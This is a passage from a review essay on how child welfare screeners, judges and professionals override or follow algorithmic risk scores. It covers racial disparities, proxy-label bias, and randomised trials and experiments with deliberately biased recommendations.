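| Staff with the score, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Staff before the tool, original data | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Score alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the score, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool, corrected data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The main result, that the gap in the staff's decisions was less than half the gap in the scores, held in both versions. But the apparent improvement since the years before the tool shrank from about 2 points to less than 1.

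The corrected data also make the comparison less even. Cheng and colleagues chose a cut-off of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the staff's decisions did. In the corrected data it would have led to many more, covering about 59% of Black and White children combined, compared with the 47% actually investigated. Other cut-offs give smaller gaps: 11.7 points if the county had investigated only the children whose scores triggered the default, and 13.9 points if it had investigated everyone with a score of 10 or more. The staff's gap of 7.1 points is still well below both, so their advantage does not depend on the cut-off, but the 17.9-point gap at a cut-off of 15 is close to the worst case for the score.

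Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this exercise is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. That is a fair defence of the county's policy, but judging human review still requires comparing it with the score alone. Allegheny County is one of the few places where anyone has done this for thousands of real cases.

### What the workers did

In July 2021 the researchers observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Screeners usually formed a view before they ran the tool, then treated the score as one more piece of information. One screener reviewed a report that a mother of four was using drugs and neglecting her children. The screener considered the score of 11 low but still recommended an investigation, because the case combined drug use, young children, serious dental problems and an earlier report of truancy. The screener said that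 one or two of these alone would not have been enough.

Another screener dealt with a family that had many earlier reports and had used public mental health services more than 50 times. The screener predicted a high score, and the tool gave a 20. But the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in investigating the home. A third screener described families that the county had just investigated and found to be coping well. When an anonymous caller repeated the allegation, the old records raised the score again.

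Nine of the 13 screeners said the tool scored families too high if they had long records with public agencies and too low if they did not. For example, a family with private insurance can see a therapist without the visits appearing in the county's data. Black families in the county tend to have more contact with public agencies, so a screener who discounts those records will tend to spare Black families an investigation more often, even without thinking about race. Five screeners did consider whether racial prejudice had affected who got reported. One of them, handling the case of a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals, believed the boy's dentist had failed to report the family for years because the boy was White.

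These workers had a theory about which way the score erred, and the doctors in the care management programme probably did not. The theory may be partly wrong. The county says that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families got without benefits. A supervisor replied that the same families may have mental health or criminal records that raise their scores.

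The interviews suggest, but do not confirm, how the staff narrowed the gap. They took place three years after the period in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool, and the researchers had shown the staff the racial figures before asking how they tried to be fair.

### How loosely following a score narrows its gap

The original figures show another reason for the narrower gap, which requires no insight into the score's bias. The table below, calculated from Cheng and colleagues' totals, shows how often the staff departed from the hypothetical policy. (It assumes that 29.5%, a figure for White children in the paper's text, is a misprint for 19.5%, since only the lower number fits the totals.)

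| What the staff did | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to investigate a child with a score of 15 or more | 31% | 35% |
| Investigated a child with a score below 15 | 45% | 40% |

In both score ranges, the staff were more likely to investigate a Black child than a White child. They narrowed the gap anyway because they did not follow the score closely. Overall they investigated about 67% of children with high scores and 42% of the others, so a high score went with only a 25-point increase in the chance of an investigation. Black children were 20 points more likely to have a high score. The part of the gap that came through the score was therefore

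0.25 × 20 = 5 points

and the other 4 of the 9 points came from the different rates within each score range. If the county had followed the score alone, a high score would have raised the chance of an investigation from 0 to 100%, and the full 20 points would have come through.

The different rates within score ranges do not prove that the staff were prejudiced, because each range is wide and Black children may have had higher scores or more serious allegations within it. But the calculation shows that a reviewer can shrink a score's disparity just by giving the score little weight, even if every override is arbitrary.

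### When the tool displayed the wrong score

For much of its first year and a half, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Some queries to the county's live database returned zeros, so a family with a long record could look as if it had none. Most of the errors were small, but some changed whether the default applied. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the staff saw and did.

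The staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not defer to the score automatically, as people with severe automation bias would have. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the staff's autonomy and warn against removing people from such decisions.

Screeners could catch these mistakes because they could look up the correct information in the county records that the tool was supposed to use. If the tool counted no earlier investigations and the screener's own search found five, the screener had good reason to think the score was too low.

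Screeners are unlikely to notice label bias by comparing the score with the county's records. Suppose the county investigated a Black family five times because neighbours and teachers were quick to report Black parents. The screener would find the same five investigations that the tool counted, and would have to question the records themselves to correct the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues also defined a wrong score as one that differed from the score a working tool would have displayed, so a screener who reproduced the working tool's label bias would appear accurate.

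The study therefore shows that staff can correct faulty inputs, but it does not show that they can correct a faulty label. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial disparities at the level they analysed.

### What changed when the county introduced the tool

While Cheng and colleagues studied the effect of adding human judgment to a score, Rittenhouse and colleagues studied what happened when the county gave screeners a score to use in their decisions. They used 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, excluding those the law requires the county to investigate.

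Before the county introduced the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterward. Among reports with similar allegations, family characteristics and scores, the gap started at 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1.

Most of the narrowing in the gap between Black and White families' investigation rates came from reports with the highest scores, 18 to 20, where a gap of about 9 percentage points shrank by 6. For most of these reports, the tool made investigation the default. A default can narrow the gap by raising both rates but raising the lower one more. Suppose, hypothetically, that screeners used to investigate 69% of high-scoring Black families and 60% of high-scoring White families. If the default raises these rates to 83% and 80%, the gap falls from 9 points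 to 3, even though the county investigates a larger share of Black families than before. The real data fit this pattern, since investigations became more common among the highest scores and the tool seems to have added investigations of White families in particular.

Among 29 screeners who handled at least 20 reports both before and after the tool's introduction, the tool also made the racial gap vary much less from one screener to another.

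There are reasons to be cautious about the 3.3-point estimate. The county introduced the tool everywhere at once, so the estimate assumes that the gap would otherwise have followed its earlier trend. Yearly figures show that the overall gap dropped sharply when the tool was introduced and then grew again, with the improvement lasting only among the highest scores. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures show a fall of 0.7 points, though they cover fewer years, count children instead of reports and make no adjustments.

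The gap in removals also shrank. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to end in a removal within three months. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool cut this gap by 1.7 points, or 48%, though the estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Their comparison group was the abuse reports that the county always investigates. Investigators did not see the scores, so any effect must have come from a change in which families they were sent to.

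Rittenhouse and colleagues also examined whether screeners made better decisions. They counted a case as missed when screeners declined to investigate and a child from the report entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell by 22% for White families and 11% for Black families. Investigations that did not lead to foster care fell by 4% for both groups, although they became more common among the reports with the highest scores.

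These results are less reassuring than they look. A family that the county investigates cannot count as a missed case, so a default that produces more investigations will reduce missed cases no matter how well it picks families. The results also measure error using the tool's own label. If the agency removes Black children too readily, some of the "missed" Black children should have stayed at home, but finding them sooner still counts as an improvement.

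In an endnote, Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the agency removes only children who have been maltreated. They argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often removals are mistaken, so comparisons over time remain informative. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but not of the comparison between Black and White families. Their second measure, investigations in which the agency confirmed no allegation, fell by 18% for both groups, but it also depends on the agency's judgement.

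Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it. It would be useful for someone without a stake in the tool to repeat the analysis, though their involvement is no reason to dismiss the findings.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, comes closer to measuring whether children were safer. It reports a trial in a large Colorado county that covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Like Allegheny's, the county's tool predicted removal within two years and gave a score from 1 to 20, but no score triggered a default decision. Teams of about five people listened to the allegation, looked at the score if the trial had assigned the household to the group with scores, and talked until they agreed on a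 decision.

Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with hospital records, which the child welfare agency does not produce. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, although chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. They also did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index that combined injuries with five other warning signs, such as exposure to drugs (p = 0.046). The average effect is small but seems to have been concentrated among the children who came to the most harm.

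The teams achieved this by choosing different children at similar scores, not by following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and having it made them no more likely to investigate children with high scores. When teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with a score talked more about who was in the household and what had recently changed. The score may have saved them from summarising a family's history, leaving more time for the new allegation.

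Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. With it, the rates were about the same. These results are uncertain because only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. The tool also seemed to narrow differences in harm between groups, but none of those changes was statistically significant. An earlier draft reported them as significant because of an error in how the statistical software ran the test.

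The law ruled out a trial arm in which decisions were based on the score alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened. They concluded that using the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated without the tool. Even under assumptions that favoured the score, they found it no better at reducing harm than teams using the tool. The teams did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

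### What caseworkers say when they disagree with a score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which caseworkers discussed 207 reports, some of them with a score. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report and were supposed to reach an initial view before looking at any score.

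Screeners accepted the score when it supported their decision, and the researchers never saw a team question a score that did. They ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." They discounted scores that contradicted their judgment, saying that the score relied too much on old records, gave too much weight to something like a parent's drinking, or didn't reflect the family's present circumstances. They dismissed one score of 19 because the problems behind it were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them.

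A high score changed only two decisions. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because the report lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker persuaded the others to take the uncertainty more seriously. Overall, scores were not significantly associated with the teams' decisions.

The caseworkers' criticisms were often sensible, since the score did leave out the current allegation. But several caseworkers mistakenly assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, when the Douglas County tool did not use criminal records. They also looked for flaws only in scores they disagreed with, so they would have missed any bias they shared with the tool. If a team saw a long history of reports as a sign of danger, and that history also raised the score, the team had no reason to ask who had made the reports.

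The Douglas County caseworkers rarely changed their minds, whereas the teams in the trial apparently made better choices because of the tool. The timing may explain the difference. Teams in Douglas County saw the score after they had reached a view, while teams in the trial saw it before the main discussion, when it could still affect what they talked about. Neither study tested this explanation, and Eiermann and colleagues recorded their meetings soon after the tool was introduced, when staff had little experience with it.

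### Why both the tool and the workers could narrow the gap

The racial gap in investigations has two parts. Black families have higher scores on average, and staff investigate Black families more often than White families with similar scores. This explains how workers made the score's decisions less unequal while the score also made theirs less unequal.

A county that followed the score alone would eliminate disparities among cases with equal scores, but disparities in the scores themselves would carry through fully to its decisions. Cheng and colleagues found that staff greatly reduced the effect of disparities in the scores by giving the score limited weight. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the default, where it applied, reduced disparities among cases with equal scores by limiting staff discretion, and both effects can occur in the same office at the same time.

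A stronger default would not necessarily narrow the racial gap further. If Allegheny County extended its default to every score of 15 or more and supervisors rarely overrode it, staff would treat families with the same score more equally, but the racial difference in scores would affect decisions more. The total gap could move back towards the 18 points that the score alone would produce.

### A smaller gap can hide poor judgement

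A smaller gap does not show that staff judged children's needs better. Suppose two groups each have 100 reported children, 20 of them in danger, and the county can investigate 50 from each group. A careful team might find 18 of the 20 in each group, while a team that chose at random would find about 10. Both teams would investigate the two groups at equal rates, but the second would miss about 10 endangered children in each group, compared with 2 for the careful team.

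The right gap between the investigation rates for Black and White families may not be zero. If poverty puts more Black children in danger, a county that investigated both groups at the same rate would leave more of the endangered Black children without help. If prejudice among callers produces many of the reports about Black families, the right investigation rate for those reports might be lower than for reports about White families. We cannot determine from the Allegheny County data which gap would match the children's needs.

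Comparing accuracy does not settle the question either. Cheng and colleagues first found that the score alone would have been correct for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. With corrected data, the staff did better, at 50.4% to the score's 48.4%. Both comparisons measured how well the score and the staff predicted a removal or another report, but the staff were mostly trying to judge other things, such as whether there was food in the house or a child was in contact with an abuser. Stapleton and colleagues compare this to evaluating a player "at a game they are not actually playing".

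Hospital records offer a better test, and the Colorado trial shows that researchers can use them. But that trial had too few Black children to establish whether staff corrected a racial bias in the label. Allegheny County has enough, and the most informative cases there are the thousands in which staff decisions went against the score. If the high-scoring Black children whom staff chose not to investigate later had no more injuries than White children whom staff also did not investigate, that would be some evidence that staff were right not to investigate those Black children's families. None of these studies reports that comparison.

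## Judges and pretrial risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides within a day or two whether the defendant can go home before trial. The judge may release the person on a promise to return, require money as bail, or keep them in jail. In many places the judge receives a risk score or a recommendation based on one.

Judges in Kentucky and New York City were more lenient towards White defendants than towards Black defendants with the same recommendation, whereas child welfare screeners in Allegheny County narrowed the racial gap in their scores. Judges nonetheless seem well placed to correct a biased score. They see every defendant, whatever the score, and hear about the alleged offence in more detail than the score includes. They also have the legal authority to disagree with the score, and often do.

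### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Most pretrial scores predict what courts call misconduct, meaning that a released defendant is arrested again or misses a court date. An arrest is a proxy label for a crime. If we ignore wrongful arrests, then for each group

rearrest rate = offending rate × chance that an offender is arrested

Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two groups commit a crime. Police catch half of the offenders from group A and three quarters of those from group B, whose neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily. The records then show rearrest rates of 10% for A and 15% for B. A model trained on those records will rate B as 50% riskier, although both groups offend at the same rate.

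The size of this error depends on the offence. Black and White Americans use marijuana at similar rates, but the American Civil Liberties Union found that in 2018 police arrested Black people for possessing it about 3.6 times as often as White people. Violent crime is different because victims often report it and can describe the offender. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato et al., 2021) compared arrest rates for violent offences by Black and White offenders in 16 states, and found that the racial difference varied in size and direction by type of crime and place. Differences in policing therefore affect a score that predicts any new arrest more than one that predicts arrest for violence, but they affect both.

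In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) put more trust in missed court dates, which depend less on police resources. A missed date is still an imperfect measure of flight, since a defendant who could not get time off work looks the same in the data as one who left the state.

### Kentucky's recommendation to release

Kentucky calculated its score from a checklist. A defendant got seven points for having another case pending, two for earlier misdemeanour convictions and two for having no verified local address. A total of up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. A court employee telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the arrest and described the case, and the judge set bail in a few minutes.

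At first, judges could ask for a defendant's risk level but got no advice on what to do with it. In June 2011 a new law required them to consider it and made release without money bail the recommended default for all defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge who overrode the default had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" was enough.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change in law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The study covers about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. High-risk defendants got no recommendation before or after the law, so they serve as the comparison group. Before the law, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released without money bail. That share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants.

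Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is hardly less risky than someone with 14, but only the first got the recommendation. Even before the law, judges were more lenient just below the line because "moderate" sounds better than "high", so Albright subtracted that earlier difference. Some judges had also ignored risk levels until the law required them to consider them. After allowing for both, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30% to 40%.

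Since most judges already knew the risk level, the recommendation gave them little new information. Albright argues that it instead let them blame the legislature if a defendant they released after following it committed a crime. Elections seem to create similar pressure to avoid blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal, with little change in misconduct.

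Even with this protection from blame, judges overrode the recommendation in roughly half the cases it applied to. The American Constitution Society (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, reported "tremendous variation" between judges in how closely they followed such recommendations.

### Who received the leniency

In conference slides titled *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright reported that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for White defendants at the same risk level. In later estimates from the same project, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, the two groups had received similar treatment at similar scores.

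The same estimates allow a comparison that few institutions make possible, between judges alone, the recommendation alone, and the two together.

| Who decided | White defendants' lead in lenient bail (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Judges before the recommendation | 1.4 |
| The recommendation, with no overrides | 3.3 |
| Judges with the recommendation | 9.3 |

Judges and the recommendation together produced a wider gap than either would have alone. Part of the contrast is arithmetic, because a rule that grants leniency to about 90% of defendants leaves much less room for a gap than judges who grant it to about half. The law helped Black defendants, but it widened the gap because it helped White defendants nearly twice as much.

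Most of the gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less, for defendants of both races, and not because individual judges treated Black defendants worse. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. If the judge in one county follows the recommendation 60% of the time, for 90 White and 10 Black defendants, and the judge in another follows it 40% of the time, for 50 of each, then together they follow it for 53% of White defendants and 43% of Black defendants, even though each judge treats both races the same.

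- White defendants released: 54 + 20 = 74 out of 140, or 53%
- Black defendants released: 6 + 20 = 26 out of 60, or 43%

Neither judge treats the races differently, so an audit of each judge's overrides would find nothing wrong, but the state still has a gap of about 10 points between the races.

When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference in its effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The 2019 slides, which used a larger set of decisions about men only, found that some of the gap among moderate-risk defendants remained within the same judge's decisions. Unequal treatment by individual judges may therefore have played a part, but the evidence for it is weaker. Nobody has established why judges in counties with more Black defendants responded less. They may have been more experienced, or have had worse luck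 with people they released earlier.

Black defendants in Kentucky averaged 6.4 points on the checklist and White defendants 5.3. If heavier policing accounted for some of that difference, a judge correcting for it would have been more lenient towards Black defendants than towards White defendants with the same score. Overall, judges' overrides instead favoured White defendants over Black defendants with the same score.

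### New York City's court attendance score

New York City's score avoids much of the problem with using arrests as a proxy, because it predicts only whether people will return to court. State law does not let judges set bail to protect public safety. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions for 87% of Black people, 88% of Hispanic people and 85% of White people, so its recommendations had almost no racial gap for judges to correct.

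The judges' decisions did contain one. The table covers people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release.

| Judge's decision | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without conditions | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Money bail | 44% | 39% | 29% |

Judges were less likely to release people with earlier convictions, missed court dates or no stable address. The tool had already counted these factors and still predicted that the person would probably return, so a judge who held them against the person was counting them twice. When Goh and colleagues adjusted for such factors, the gap in release rates between Black and White people fell from 17 points to 9. Double counting therefore seems to explain a good part of the gap, though some of it remained among people with similar records.

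Goh and colleagues call the extra weight on these factors statistically unjustified, citing a finding that 90% of people who were recommended for release by the tool and then released attended every court date. But judges chose whom to release, and if they detained those most likely to miss court, the 90% would overstate the attendance rate to expect from everyone the tool recommended for release. The researchers also could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendations, so some apparent overrides may be judges deciding as they always had.

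### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges in Virginia have used a risk score since 2003 to help decide which convicted people to spare from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied it in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a 2019 working paper finalized in 2024. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than would be expected from their scores, and followed the scores less over time.

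In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, following the score strictly might have slightly increased racial disparities. This is compatible with the previous finding because the judges, like the screeners in Allegheny County, may also have limited the effect of racial differences in the scores. In Kentucky, if judges limited that effect at all, they did so too little to narrow the gap.

The largest change in the simulation was that full compliance would have sent relatively more people under 23 to prison, because young people reoffend more often and therefore get higher scores. Judges tend to see youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score may agree with the prediction and still think prison is the wrong sentence. Bail decisions are easier to evaluate as predictions, because the law allows judges to pursue fewer goals.

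### How researchers estimate outcomes they cannot see

When a judge jails someone whose risk score fell in the range recommended for release, it is hard to tell whether the override was right, because no one can observe what that person would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem, and researchers have tried two main ways of estimating the missing outcomes.

Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This assumption fails if judges had information that the score left out. If they imprisoned the more dangerous people at each score, the assumption underestimates how often those people would have reoffended.

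A better method uses the fact that some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 out of every 100 defendants, and 10 of them commit misconduct. A lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, and 16 do. Since the two judges see similar defendants, the extra 20 people whom the lenient judge releases account for the extra 6 cases of misconduct. Their rate is

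(16 − 10) / (90 − 70) = 30%

This method estimates the risk of people whom a strict judge would have jailed, using everything the judge knew. Researchers still have to extrapolate for the last 10 defendants, whom neither judge releases.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used differences in leniency between judges to compare their decisions with a machine-learning model's. In simulations, the model could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in misconduct, while also reducing racial disparities. Judges tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offences and to jail low-risk people charged with serious ones. The main outcome was missed court dates, so uneven policing probably distorted this comparison less than it would one based on arrests.

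### The few judges who improved on the algorithm

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang also used random assignment, but to study judges' overrides of the algorithm. For each of 62 bail judges, they estimated whether the overrides led to less misconduct than following the algorithm would have, with the same number of people released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better.

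To find out what the better judges were doing, the researchers searched case reports for facts the algorithm did not use, such as aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these facts helped predict the decisions of the better judges but not those of the others. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict whether someone will flee, even though it seems like a sign that they will.

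Both groups of judges could use information beyond the score, but only one group seems to have picked out the information that mattered. This explanation is tentative because the better group had so few judges, but it suggests that giving reviewers more information will not help unless they know which parts to use.

### A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a score based on nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the first randomised field trial of such a score with real judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges received the PSA in a randomly selected subset of the trial's 1,891 cases.

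Judges who were given the risk score in the trial followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but their decisions were no more accurate than decisions made without it. There was no significant difference in how often judges released people who went on to reoffend, or in how often they were harsh with people who would not have reoffended. This held for men and women and across racial groups. A trial of this size could have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

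The trial mainly tests whether the score improves judges' decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same data to test whether judges improve on the score, and found that the PSA alone would have made more errors than judges alone, mostly by recommending money bail for people who did not need it. This result is more favourable to human judgement than those from Kentucky or New York. Kleinberg's model outperformed judges but the PSA did not, so findings about one score do not necessarily apply to another.

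### When a correct override counts as a mistake

Researchers can use random assignment to estimate whether police would have arrested a jailed defendant after release, but not whether that person would have offended. In the earlier example, 20% of each group would offend, but the rearrest rates are 10% for A and 15% for B. If a court's policy is to detain anyone whose predicted chance of rearrest is above 12%, the recommendation would be to release everyone in A and detain everyone in B.

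A judge who knows how the police patrol might override the score and release people from group B as well. Out of 100 people released from each group, 20 will commit a crime. But police will arrest 10 from A and 15 from B, so a study that uses arrests to measure crime will conclude that the judge released people who were too dangerous. The study would reach this conclusion even if it could observe every defendant, because it evaluates the override using arrests, the same label that biased the score.

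Biased arrest data can also distort estimates of discrimination. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, by the economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull, estimates that about two thirds of the gap in release rates between Black and White defendants in New York City is unwarranted, meaning that it remains between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The paper's measure of misconduct includes new arrests. If police are quicker to arrest Black defendants for the same behaviour, the method will wrongly attribute some of the gap to differences in risk, and the true unwarranted share will be higher than two thirds.

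None of these studies measures offending independently of the police. Some rely less on arrests by using missed court dates, which measure flight but do not show who commits crimes. Albright compares bail decisions at equal scores without using later arrests as a standard, so the comparison can show that judges widened a gap but not which of their overrides were right. A proper test would need an independent measure of offending, such as confidential interviews with released defendants, much as the Colorado child welfare trial used hospital records. Without one, a judge who released Black defendants because heavy patrols had inflated their scores could be among the nine in ten judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang rated worse than the algorithm.

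## Experiments that gave people biased recommendations

Researchers who study judges or child welfare screeners at work cannot control the scores those people see, and they often cannot tell which overrides were right. In an experiment, researchers can choose how the advice is wrong and show it to only some participants, so any difference between the groups is an effect of the advice. The experiments are somewhat less realistic, though, because most participants spend a few minutes on written cases and no real patient or prisoner bears the consequences.

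### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's research centre ran a three-stage experiment to test whether professionals would resist a system they knew might discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

1. In February 2023, 528 people from Italy and Germany acted as applicants. To stand in for job performance, they did as many sums as they could in five minutes. To stand in for repaying a loan, they received 100 tokens, which an investment turned into 300, and decided how many to give back.
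2. The researchers trained two kinds of model to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
3. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. A random 477 saw the generic model's grades, 474 saw the fair model's, and 460 decided alone. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had actually performed.

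The researchers told the professionals which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. In one example, it showed two plus signs for being male and two minus signs for being female.

Someone who picks a man after the system recommends him may be deferring to the system or may simply prefer men. To separate these explanations, Gaudeul and colleagues asked each professional how much a characteristic mattered and which type of applicant they favoured before showing them any applicants. A better grade raised an applicant's chances even after accounting for the applicant's characteristics. Choices followed stated preferences about equally closely in all three groups, so the systems made people neither less nor more likely to act on their own preferences.

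Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic system, professionals instead favoured men and also disadvantaged Italians. Despite the warning, they followed the generic system as readily as others followed the fair one.

Neither group followed its system closely. Even when the overall grades differed by two steps, the professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet this small influence still turned a preference for women into a preference for men. When people's own leanings are small, a biased system can reverse them even if people give its advice little weight.

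Professionals also followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched theirs, according to the paper. This is weak evidence of selective trust, because someone who prefers men will often agree with a system that favors men even without looking at its grades.

The experiment involved no label bias, because the models predicted the same performance that determined the professionals' pay. Most professionals would have earned more by always following either system, so anyone who resisted the generic one out of fairness probably gave up money. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A doctor who corrects a spending score faces less of this conflict, at least if the programme exists to help the sickest patients. Professionals might therefore be more willing to correct label bias than open discrimination,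 if they could recognise label bias.

The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The result for nationality supports the second point, since people took nationality into account even when using the fair system, which ignored it.

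Participants in another experiment followed biased hiring advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave people recommendations from a racially biased system. *BiasLab* (2026), a later study of language models in human resources, reports that participants chose the candidates the system favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. The 90% is a maximum, not an average, so it exaggerates the contrast with the Commission's 55%, but deference clearly varies widely between experimental designs.

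### Clinicians with a biased diagnostic model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians diagnosed two patients without a model and six with a model's predictions. Three of those six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

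The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. Its explanation was a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray it had used. The heatmap might highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia, so a clinician who understood the heatmap would have good reason to distrust the prediction.

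| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

Without heatmaps, the biased model worsened clinicians' performance nearly four times as much as the standard model improved it. This looks like automation bias in the strict sense, because the clinicians had the test results and did better when they relied on those alone.

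The heatmaps did not clearly reduce the damage done by the biased model. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have slightly increased the damage or undone more than half of it.

Later work has not shown explanations to be much more useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

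Explanations of this kind would probably be even less effective against label bias, because they describe how a model got from its inputs to its prediction. For a spending score, an explanation would list past bills and diagnoses. These are sensible predictors of spending, so none would look as out of place as bone density does in a diagnosis of pneumonia.

### An instruction or a flag

The wording of advice can matter as much as its content. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise for *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and in each case chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn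 violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as White or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

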